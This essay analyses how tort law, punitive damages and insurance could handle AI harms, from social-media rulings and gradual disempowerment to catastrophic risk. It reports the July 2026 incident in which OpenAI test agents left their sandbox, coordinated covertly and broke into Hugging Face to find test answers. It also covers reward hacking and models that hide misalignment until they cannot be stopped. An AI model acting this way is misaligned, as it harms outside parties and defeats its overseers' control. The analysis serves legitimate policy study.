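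None of the $567 million will go to the teenagers as damages. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that $420 million will pay for treatment and the rest for prevention, screening and other costs over five years. A teenager with an anxiety disorder may get therapy from the fund, but one who lost a thousand evenings to Instagram without becoming ill will get nothing. So although the judge could add up harm across a whole state, he counted only mental illness and sexual exploitation, which a doctor or a police officer would recognize as injuries. If the harm were slightly worse judgment, it is not obvious what an abatement fund would pay for.

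The judge also limited himself to harms that are happening now and to "highly probable risks of harm". That still goes further than a damages claim, because a court can act before some of the injuries occur. But it wouldn't cover a model like the one in the earlier example, which steals money once in 10 billion tasks.

Other governments have settled. In May, Meta settled with a Kentucky school district that wanted social media companies to pay its mental health costs, a few weeks before the first trial of that kind was due to start (Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026)). In August, it reached a proposed settlement with nearly every state, which had sued under laws on children's privacy, false advertising and unfair competition. Meta would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if rival platforms adopt similar protections (Washington Examiner's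 *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026)). California will spend the share of each payment set aside for young people on preventing or treating harm (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026)).

Meta also told reporters that it would appeal the New Mexico ruling (Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026)), so a higher court may still adopt Oklahoma's view.

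### When every system works as sold

In all of these cases, somebody could at least point to a product that did something wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a far worse outcome in which nobody could identify such a product.

They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they need people. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, so they have a reason to keep people reasonably content. If AI systems can do most work better and more cheaply, each company has a reason to switch to them, and companies that refuse will lose business to those that switch. People then have less income to spend and less power to strike. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters.

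Fixing one part of this can weaken another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. In the milder version of the scenario, people stay rich but no longer decide much. In the severe version, they can't afford land or energy because AI systems put both to more profitable use. Kulveit's team thinks the loss of influence could be permanent and could plausibly end in human extinction.

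None of this requires an AI system to break a rule. They write that the drift can happen "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

Suppose an AI system handles claims for an insurance company. It does what its specification requires, so it has no manufacturing defect, and it works as well as its buyer expected. A design claim would need a safer alternative, which is hard to think of because the system contributes to the harm by being good at its job. If the developer made it worse, the insurer would buy a rival's. If ten million such systems together deprive people of control over the economy, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Each system's share of the risk is therefore close to zero and easily outweighed by its benefits, so a jury could correctly find every one of them safe.

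The pollution argument from New Mexico doesn't solve the problem either. It lets a court hold one factory responsible for its share of a dirty river, but each factory still has to emit something dirty, whereas the claims system produces correctly processed claims. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the related point that gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event behind it. It recommends doing much of the risk management downstream, in how society adopts AI and provides for people.

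*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, notes that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. Voters might also stop the process while they still could. Kulveit's team replies that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion long before then. Nobody has tested that claim, but the team proposes measures that might, such as the share of GDP that goes to AI and the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems.

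Even if the scenario is likely, it may not be an objection to the legal concept of defect in particular. The claims system isn't misaligned either, since it does what its developer and buyer intended. Kulveit's team applies the word "alignment" to economies and states as well as to AI systems, and only the economies and states go wrong in their scenario. An alignment researcher who inspected the claims system would find it aligned, just as the jury would find it free of defects. People who examine one product at a time can't detect this kind of catastrophe with either concept.

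### How far collective suits can reach

Defenders of liability can reply that the law has tools for adding up small harms. The most obvious is the class action, in which one case decides the claims of many people. It could in principle combine 500 million losses of $2 into a $1 billion lawsuit.

Members of a class action need to have enough in common, and users of the April update had very different experiences. One may have quit a job after ChatGPT praised the idea, while most asked for a recipe or help with an email. Cheng's averages can't show which users were worse off. Many companies' terms of service also require customers to give up class actions, and the Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Paying subscribers have the simplest claim, since they all bought the same thing. At $20 a month, four days of ChatGPT are worth about $2.70. A refund would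 give users of the free version nothing, and it would be the same size if the update had done a hundred times as much damage.

State attorneys general avoid most of these problems. New Mexico didn't have to prove what harm each of the 75,000 instances had caused. But its penalty was for deception, so a developer that openly advertised a flattering chatbot would be much harder to penalize, and OpenAI publicly described its own mistake within about a week. New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez complained after his victory that the state had not updated its consumer protection act since 1970, Raw Story reports. A state also needs a defendant with money. Tennessee, under Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti, and other states are now trying to protect consumers in the bankruptcy of Character.AI.

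Legislators could also widen the definition of harm, as the AI LEAD Act would by including "distortion of a person's behavior". Under a definition like that, being half a point less willing to apologize might count as an injury, and the flattering update would fit the concept of defect much better. Each user would still have to show that they had been affected this way, and courts would need a way to distinguish a flattering chatbot from an ordinary advertisement, which is also meant to change people's behavior.

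None of this is enough for gradual disempowerment, because the people who buy the AI systems get what they pay for and nobody deceives them. The problem comes from competition. Judge Biedscheid faced a small version of it when New Mexico asked him to make Meta remove infinite scroll and autoplay, which rival platforms also use. He declined, partly because the change could have put Meta at an unreasonable disadvantage, and said such industry-wide features were a matter for legislators or regulators (Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*).

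The states' settlement with Meta deals with this more cleverly by setting a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. That might work for a few social media companies, all of which the states can sue. In the scenario Kulveit's team describes, the competitors include almost every employer and every government, and nobody has grounds to sue them for buying software that does its job well.

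## Punitive damages for near misses: catastrophes no court can compensate

Unlike gradual disempowerment, a sudden catastrophe caused by a misaligned model could give millions of people good claims, but no company could pay them. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, therefore proposes making developers pay for that risk in advance. When a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for having risked the catastrophe as well as for the harm the accident caused. Weil first circulated the proposal in January 2024 as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, and the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish the current version, "Closing the AI Accountability Gap", in 2027.

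### Why compensation fails for the largest harms

In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil describes harms that are "practically non-compensable". Some are too expensive to compensate. If a model killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. Weil understands that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, enough to cover a thousand of those deaths. In a worse catastrophe the courts might stop working, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

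Insurers usually want a limit on the largest possible loss before they cover a risk (*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, 2026), but the worst AI risks have no obvious limit. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, but think that policies worth billions of dollars could be available for AI agents by 2030. Even those would pay for very little of a $10 trillion loss.

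The limit on what a company can pay also distorts its choices. Suppose a developer's assets and insurance come to $10 billion. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm costs the developer $10 million in expected damages. A model with the same chance of causing $10 trillion of harm also costs it $10 million, because it can't pay more than $10 billion. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much more harm it does.

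Liability also relies on people being able to correct a product after it first causes harm. After a toaster burns someone, the company can recall the other toasters, and its competitors can check theirs. If people permanently lose control of an AI system, a court order to switch it off is useless, and nobody can build a safer version afterward.

### Strict liability, insurance and punitive damages

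Weil's first step is a form of strict liability that doesn't depend on a defect. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he says that a design-defect claim would turn on whether a reasonable alternative design could have prevented the injury, so the developer wins if nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model safe. He sees the same gap in negligence law. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding, but not whether she needed such a heavy car. He would therefore have courts treat training and releasing frontier models as abnormally dangerous activities, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Whoever engages in such activities pays for the resulting harm, however careful they were.

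Weil thinks courts have the power to do this but probably won't unprompted. He has worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make a developer strictly liable when its model does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it. The developer would be liable only if no user or intermediary intended or could have anticipated the model's conduct.

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence law, because a court can find that a company was careless to release a product at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would sympathize with a developer that argued nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behavior. He seems right about an obviously reckless release, but it's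 less clear how a jury would treat a useful model that carried a small chance of disaster.

Weil's second step is compulsory liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or its own investors to put up enough money instead. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that this brings in a more cautious decision-maker and makes developers pay for risk from the day of release. The requirement should help most with overconfident developers. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suspects that the most successful developers will tend to be those that most underestimate the danger.

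The third step deals with harm too large to insure. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually for outrageous conduct. Weil would award them after a near miss, which is an accident small enough to compensate but caused by a fault that could also cause a catastrophe.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The system was clearly misaligned, but it revealed this in a fairly limited way, perhaps because it cared about nothing beyond the trial. Suppose the jury finds that releasing it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive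 damages as well as the $100,000. (The July 2026 intrusion involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, may be a real near miss.)

### How the formula divides the risk among claimants

Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A claimant's punitive damages, S, are:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the total uncompensable harm that a reasonable person would have expected when the developer trained or released the system. CP is the claimant's compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm that the system could be expected to cause. Dividing CP by CT gives the claimant's share of the compensable harm.

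The last fraction adjusts for how closely the small harm is related to the large one. EP is an elasticity that measures how much the large risk falls when the developer takes steps to prevent the claimant's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the small harm also halve the large risk, EP is 1. If they cut the large risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

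Suppose a model poses $200 million of uninsurable risk, and its developer also expects it to cause $20 million of smaller harm, half through bad tax advice and half through thefts in which the model deceives its supervisors. Better tax training would not reduce the large risk, so the elasticity for tax advice is 0. Preventing the thefts would reduce the large risk in proportion, so the elasticity for theft is 1, and the average is 0.5. A company that lost $1 million to theft has suffered one-twentieth of the expected smaller harm, and the elasticity for theft is twice the average. The company would therefore get $200 million × 1/20 × 2, or $20 million, in punitive damages. A client who lost $1 million to bad tax advice would get the $1 million back but no punitive damages. Ten thefts of this size would bring total punitive damages to $200 million, equal to the uninsurable risk.

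Weil defines CT as expected harm, but he suggests that estimating it mostly means working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. That shortcut can make the awards too small. His clinical-trial figures divide the $2 billion among the participants as if the accident had been certain to happen. If it had only a one-in-five chance, an award of $2 billion would cost the developer $400 million on average, far less than the risk it took. The award would have to be $10 billion, or $100 million per participant, to make up the difference.

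### When near misses are rare

The award needed to cover the whole risk therefore depends heavily on how many near misses the developer should expect. Suppose a model has a 1-in-50,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $200 million. If the developer can expect 0.2 near misses, meaning a one-in-five chance of having one, punitive damages must be $1 billion per near miss. If it can expect only 0.01, they must be $20 billion.

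A company as valuable as OpenAI might be able to raise $20 billion, but most developers couldn't. The table below assumes that a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion for any one near miss.

| Near misses expected | Award needed for each | Most the developer can pay for each | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |
| 0.02 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $200 million |
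| 0.01 | $20 billion | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 0.0001 | $2 trillion | $10 billion | $1 million |

The last row matters most for catastrophic misalignment. A model that understands its situation might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. It would cause almost no near misses, because it would avoid anything that might get it retrained. The danger to everyone else is the same in all four rows, but in the last one the developer bears only half of one percent of it. The scheme would therefore charge a developer more for a system that shows its faults early than for one that hides them until it can't be stopped.

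Weil told The Cognitive Revolution that if the worst loss is $10 trillion and the most a developer can insure is $1 trillion, near misses have to be ten times as likely as catastrophes for punitive damages to work. At the $10 billion limit he mentions elsewhere, they would have to be a thousand times as likely. He calls a world without enough near misses a "hostile world".

He gives several reasons to hope we don't live in one. A misaligned system may have narrow goals and not mind being caught once it has achieved them. It may try to take control too early and fail, perhaps because it expects its developer to change its goals soon. A developer also can't be sure whether it has built a system that would give no warning or a slightly different one that would. Partial deterrence may be enough where safety is cheap. In the 0.01 row, the developer would still pay for any precaution that removed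 the risk for less than $100 million.

These points are reasonable for systems that are somewhat misaligned and not very cunning. They are much less reassuring about a highly capable system that hides its aims well, the kind that worries many researchers most. For that case, Weil would add a regulator that would mainly decide how much insurance each developer needs, but could also ask a court to block a model if liability and insurance weren't enough to control the risk. He expects such powers to be politically very difficult to obtain.

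### Removing the warning instead of the fault

A developer facing billions of dollars in punitive damages might train its model to avoid embarrassing accidents without fixing the underlying fault. Weil raised this worry in his AXRP interview, and the formula is meant to prevent the problem. Suppose juries base CT on the harm expected at release, and a developer cuts its expected near misses from 0.2 to 0.01 without reducing the chance of catastrophe. Each award then rises from $1 billion to $20 billion, so the developer's expected punitive damages stay at $200 million. The elasticity weight also makes awards largest for the injuries whose prevention would most reduce the chance of catastrophe.

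This works only while the developer can pay. If it can pay at most $10 billion, the same change halves its expected bill, so hiding the fault would save it $100 million. A developer could also hide a fault by accident. When Anthropic's researchers gave their misaligned model ordinary safety training, it behaved well in conversation but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. A company that did the same in good faith would have fewer near misses and might think it had solved the problem.

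### Can a jury estimate the chance of a catastrophe?

To estimate N, Weil suggests evaluating the model in two stages. Testers would first estimate whether the model could cause a disaster by a particular route, and then how likely it would be to do so if it could. Adding up the risks from the known routes would give a minimum, since testers might have missed some. The jury would have to judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known at release, and not inflate it because something later went wrong.

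Thorstad and Dung, or people who share their views, would presumably testify as experts on opposite sides. If one expert put the chance of a $10 trillion loss at 1 in 50,000 and the other at 1 in 50 million, N would be $200 million by the first estimate and $200,000 by the second. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts to improvise estimates that vary wildly. He thinks some developers would conclude that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research.

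Weil replies that the estimates don't have to be accurate, as long as juries aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average they expect to pay. He adds that a regulator needs a similar estimate to decide how strict a rule should be, and must make it before anyone has seen the system fail. His second reply is strong. The first has a problem because bankruptcy limits what developers pay on high awards but not on low ones. Suppose the right award is $8 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $15 billion. The average award is right, but a developer that can pay only $10 billion will expect to pay $5.5 billion on average.

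Ramakrishnan's point that lawsuits discourage testing applies more strongly to punitive damages for near misses, because a court might multiply a developer's damages by a figure taken from the developer's own tests.

American law would also have to change. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are wary of awards far larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial the ratio would be 200 to 1. Courts do have some precedent for counting harm that didn't happen. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million award on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, which would include nearly everyone a catastrophe would kill. Some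 states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages, which would undermine Weil's second step.

Weil admits that courts are unlikely to make these changes, and he would prefer legislation. A statute could also announce the rule before the first accident, whereas a court has to wait for a case. He stresses that developers only have to expect to pay damages for the rule to deter them, and if it deterred them perfectly, there would be no damages to collect.

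### Care when bankruptcy is likely

Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability for the largest harms for a reason Weil largely shares. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it takes the more profitable option. Under negligence it has a reason to choose the safer one, because a jury might then decide that it had been careful enough and owed nothing. Its lawyers could also cite that prospect to argue for more safety work.

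Weil could answer that his punitive damages would differ between the two options, since the expected harm is $10 billion in one and $50 billion in the other. But this again requires near misses and a developer that could pay the damages.

Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows that negligence has a similar weakness. A developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. Basic precautions cost $10 million and cut the risk from 2% to 1%. A $50 million program cuts it to 0.5%, and a $200 million program to 0.1%. The $200 million program is the best for society because it prevents $1.8 billion more in expected damage than the basic precautions, for an extra $190 million.

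Under strict liability, the developer's expected costs, including precautions, are $60 million with the basic precautions, $75 million with the middle program and $205 million with the best, so it will choose the basic precautions. Under negligence, the middle program becomes the cheapest choice if it would satisfy a jury. But the best program would cost $200 million even if it guaranteed victory in court, so the developer still wouldn't buy it. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence improves the incentive, but it can't make a company spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million.

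### The state as insurer

Trout agrees with Weil about strict liability and compulsory insurance, but not about punitive damages. Besides criticizing courts' estimates and the novelty of the damages, he thinks suitable near misses might be hard to find. He would instead have the government charge developers directly for the uninsurable risk. Every developer that trained a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the expected cost of a disaster, and the government would take on the liability in return.

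A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be. To estimate the probabilities, it would survey independent experts and the developers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which each person gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will answer. The agency pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, honesty is the best strategy for anyone who expects most of the others to be honest. Developers would want low fees, so the agency could ignore each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

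If the survey put the risk at 1 in 50,000, the developer in the earlier example would pay $200 million in advance, whether it expected 0.2 near misses or none. This is an advantage over Weil's plan when a system hides its misalignment. But the fee would be this large only if the experts suspected the system. If they put the risk at 1 in 5 million, it would be $2 million. Although the survey rewards experts for honest answers, those answers may still be wrong. For the worst risks, the fee would work as a tax on danger rather than as insurance, because, as Trout concedes, a government couldn't pay for human extinction any more than a company could.

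His main precedent is nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act became law in 1957, when private companies were reluctant to build reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country share the excess, up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across 95 reactors. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total from both layers at $15.5 billion, and a surcharge can add a little more. Beyond that, the Commission says only that Congress is committed to deciding whether further relief is needed, which doesn't guarantee that everyone will be paid.

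Because every owner pays for one owner's accident, owners have good reason to watch each other. Trout describes a case in which a utility ignored warnings from an industry body that inspects American plants. The body took its warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. He also thinks that a cap on liability does less damage than it seems to, since bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. Victims would have more money available to them if the law set the cap well above what a company could pay by itself and made insurance compulsory.

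But no American accident has tested the larger layers. The worst, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of roughly $70 million. A $10 trillion loss would be more than 600 times what both layers provide. The second layer also depends on many reactors sharing the cost, whereas only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. To raise the same $15 billion, five developers would have to pay $3 billion each. Trout acknowledges that the government's fees for nuclear operators weren't a good model either, because they depended on a plant's maximum power output and gave owners no reason to run it more safely.

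Weil rejects the nuclear precedent for AI. He argues that society can take over the remaining risk from a nuclear plant because regulators know how to make one safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He therefore wants AI developers to bear as much of the risk as possible. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also objects that state-backed compensation may leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. Trout answers that the public already carries this risk, because no government could refuse to help after a disaster, and that a fee at least charges developers for it.

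Weil has since joined Trout and many others in writing *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which suggests that AI developers insure one another through a jointly owned company, with a government backstop for the largest losses. It also records a remaining disagreement, since limiting punitive damages would make developers easier to insure but Weil wants to expand them.

### Defective in advance, but with nobody to sue

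None of these proposals needs the concept of defect. Weil avoids it because he expects product liability to fail when nobody knows how to build a safer system. That is sometimes true, but the risk-utility test can handle more of these cases than he suggests.

Jurors applying the California instruction consider how grave and how likely the potential harm was. A catastrophe that nobody can reverse or pay for is a very grave harm, but the calculation is otherwise the same as for any other product. Suppose a model has a 1-in-50,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, and the developer could remove that risk with a $50 million safeguard. The safeguard would prevent $200 million of expected loss, so the model is defective without it from the day it goes on sale. The developer's insolvency wouldn't change this result, because it limits what the developer would pay without reducing the victims'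 losses.

The answer is less clear if no safeguard exists. Texas would require the claimant to show a safer alternative design. A version without access to bank accounts or other companies' computers might qualify, though the developer would say it was a different and much less useful product. Waiting six months for better safety methods might be wisest, but it may not count as an alternative design. The Restatement (Third) leaves room for courts to find a product defective without an alternative design if it is extremely dangerous and has little value, but most AI models don't fit that description. In California, where an alternative design is only one factor, a jury could still find that the risks outweighed the benefits. It could also decide that a very useful model was worth a 1-in-50,000 chance of killing a million people, and so was not defective. Many people would find that conclusion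 hard to accept, but it would come from weighing risks against benefits, not from a requirement that someone already be hurt.

Even when the test shows a defect in advance, nobody can use product liability to act on it. Before the catastrophe, nobody has an injury to sue over, and a 1-in-50,000 risk is far from the imminent harm that federal courts require before they will order a company to stop. Afterwards, the victims have claims, but there may be no solvent defendant to pay them or no court to hear them. After a near miss, someone with a small injury may be able to prove the defect, but under current law they would normally recover only for that injury. A regulator wouldn't have to wait for a claimant, and some recent AI statutes set thresholds for catastrophe that apply before anyone is hurt.

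## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: an unsold model acting in ways nobody designed

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider it the first real loss of control over an AI system. Unlike Anthropic's cheating research model, these models harmed someone outside the company that developed them. But the most capable of them had never been on sale, and nobody at OpenAI had designed or wanted what it did.

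### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, a model has to exploit a weakness in a particular piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) reduced the models' usual safeguards to find out the most they could do. It intended the models to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet and looked for the answers elsewhere. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR counted more than 1,200 agents (copies of the models working in parallel) that used this message board and about 700 that carried out the attack.

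OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as actions "that no human directed" and calls them misaligned with the tasks the company had assigned. OpenAI thinks they came partly from training. During a training run that contributed to the main model, elaborate attempts to cheat became more common, and the training then reinforced them. MacDiarmid's team produced this kind of reward hacking on purpose. The unauthorized cooperation probably came from training on tasks where OpenAI does want models to cooperate.

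The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most already had the right answer, but they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it.

The damage was fairly small. The agents took a limited amount of private data and some login credentials from Hugging Face, and used accounts at four other services. Hugging Face had to contain and investigate the intrusion. No physical injuries have been reported, though Booth notes that the same behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

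The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part and put some of Hugging Face's private test data where anyone could see it.

### No sale, no product claim

If a crash-test car with cut brake lines leaves the track and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue, but the claim would be for careless testing rather than a defective product, because nobody had sold the car.

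Ramakrishnan thinks the same is true of AI. Because of the sale requirement, product liability doesn't cover a model that a developer uses only internally. He imagines a company that uses an unreleased model to sell its other chatbots on message boards. The model validates a stranger's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. If the company had sold access to the model, the brother could bring much the same claim as the bank in *First County Bank*. Because it didn't, he would have to prove negligence.

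Similar gaps arise when a thief steals a model's weights from its developer, or when a developer lends a model to an outside tester whose employee misuses it. None of these cases involves a sale, though the developer may have been careless, and negligence law can apply.

The missing sale also affects the definition of a defect, because defects are assessed at the time of sale. A court could sensibly use the day the developer first let the model act on real systems instead, but it would be making new law.

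GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't solve the problem, even though customers had access to it and the pacemaker judgment suggests that a fault in one copy could count against the others. The copies that entered Hugging Face's systems were OpenAI's own and ran with fewer safeguards than the ones customers used.

Courts have extended strict liability beyond sales before. In *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), California's Supreme Court applied it to companies that lease out goods. Ramakrishnan replies that in such cases somebody still supplied the product to others for commercial reasons. He also worries about who else would become liable, because product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution. If it covered models that developers give away without a commercial motive, a hobbyist who built an app on one might be liable for a suicide. That is a good reason to be careful with free downloads, but it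 applies much less to internal use, where the developer is the only possible defendant because there is no chain of distribution.

The gap could matter a great deal for catastrophic misalignment. Ramakrishnan notes that many people in the industry expect some of the worst risks to come from internal use, for example if misaligned agents took over a company's automated research. A developer's newest and most capable model is also likely to be one it hasn't sold yet.

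### What Hugging Face could sue for

Hugging Face would have a second problem because most of its loss was probably time and money. Ramakrishnan discusses a nearly identical case, in which a model repeatedly gets into a company's database. It damages nothing, but the company spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. He concludes that current tort law offers no remedy, and cites *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). In that case, California's Supreme Court ruled for a former employee who had sent mass emails to Intel's staff, because the emails had neither damaged nor slowed Intel's computers.

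Hugging Face might have a stronger claim than Intel did, since the agents took data and ran their own programs on its servers. It could not claim under the EU's new product liability directive, because only human beings can. But an attack that shut down a hospital would injure people, and product liability clearly covers that kind of harm.

If Hugging Face could get past this problem, it would have a strong negligence case. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and also saw forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI closed one route, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests, but the people handling the outage didn't know about the message board. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests.

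Weil argues that negligence claims against AI developers will often fail on causation, because a victim has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury, and nobody can trace what happens inside a model. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Hugging Face might not even need that inference, because OpenAI itself says that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

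None of this means a lawsuit is likely. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and the two companies investigated the incident together.

### What counts as a trained model's design

Suppose there were no sale requirement and a jury had to apply California's risk-utility instruction, including its questions about a safer alternative design. Ramakrishnan thinks those questions work when the fault lies in the instructions a developer wrote for its model, as the family alleges in *Raine*. But engineers do not design a model's weights directly. If a dangerous tendency emerged in training and the developer missed it, he thinks asking about "an alternative design" will either confuse jurors or be an indirect way of asking how much the developer should have tested. Under a negligence instruction, jurors would consider that question directly.

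Sharkey takes a broader view of design. She argues that a developer's choices in training, such as how it cleans the data and tests the model, can support a product liability claim. The two scholars agree that these choices matter and disagree mostly about how the law should classify them.

The July incident is an easier case than this debate suggests, because OpenAI later tested an alternative. It measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that running the model with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. A claimant could therefore point to a safer version of the whole system without knowing what the model's weights should have been.

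Another alternative was to remove the 198 tasks, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, or to train the models to stop when they were stuck, as OpenAI is now doing. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198.

OpenAI's best answer would be that ordinary safeguards defeat the purpose of such a test, because a company has to see a model without them to learn how dangerous it could be, and the public benefits from an accurate result. This is a good argument for removing the model's own restraints. But it doesn't justify leaving out the monitoring, which would have had little effect on the score, or using a weak test environment. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has audited the safety of nuclear plants, told Booth that the environment was never truly sealed.

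Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring a round of tests costs $200,000, and that without it there is a 1% chance of a break-in that costs other companies $50 million. If the monitoring reliably prevents the break-in, it saves $500,000 on average, so the developer should pay for it. The calculation is the same as for the toaster. But monitoring and stronger containment are precautions a careful company takes, not changes to the model's design, and a court can do the same calculation in a negligence case without asking whether the developer sold the model.

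On the known facts, the system OpenAI ran would probably fail the risk-utility test if the test applied. An expert inside the company could have made a good case for this in late May, well before Hugging Face suffered any loss. So the sale requirement and the kind of loss would be more certain to defeat a product liability claim than the difficulty of finding a design.

### Whether the agents did as they were told

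Some commentators doubt that any of the models' behavior was undesigned. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writes that investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions but that these "do not make a rogue AI". He distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. In its simplest form, this view holds that the models hacked because OpenAI asked them to and reduced the safeguards. OpenAI's first statement partly supports this view, since it described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

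This is a fair description of how the episode began. The agents looked for the answers because OpenAI had told them to. But OpenAI had asked them to attack a particular piece of software, not another company. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, and one called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but continued it. Others recognized this and refused. If some agents could refuse and still do their assigned work, the assignment didn't require the attack.

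A few agents also stopped working on their own tasks and instead collected access and credentials that might be useful to what they called the "swarm". Nobody had given them that aim, and pursuing it is closer to the behavior that worries alignment researchers.

A court doesn't have to decide what goal the agents were pursuing. A robot lawnmower that crosses a busy road to cut the neighbor's grass is dangerous even though it is still pursuing the goal its maker gave it. The risk-utility test would treat it as dangerous whatever goal it was pursuing. Misalignment also covers both unintended actions and unintended goals.

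Dubach's distinction matters more for the remedy. A better test environment would fix a fault that was only in the environment, but if training had made the models more willing to cheat, the fault could reappear wherever they have tools and a difficult task. OpenAI has found problems in both the test environment and the training, and says it is changing both.

### The AI LEAD Act: writing trained behavior into "design"

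One possible fix is to change the legal definitions. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Its definition of "design" includes training data selection, training, testing, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product. A developer could no longer argue that it discovered a dangerous tendency rather than designed it.

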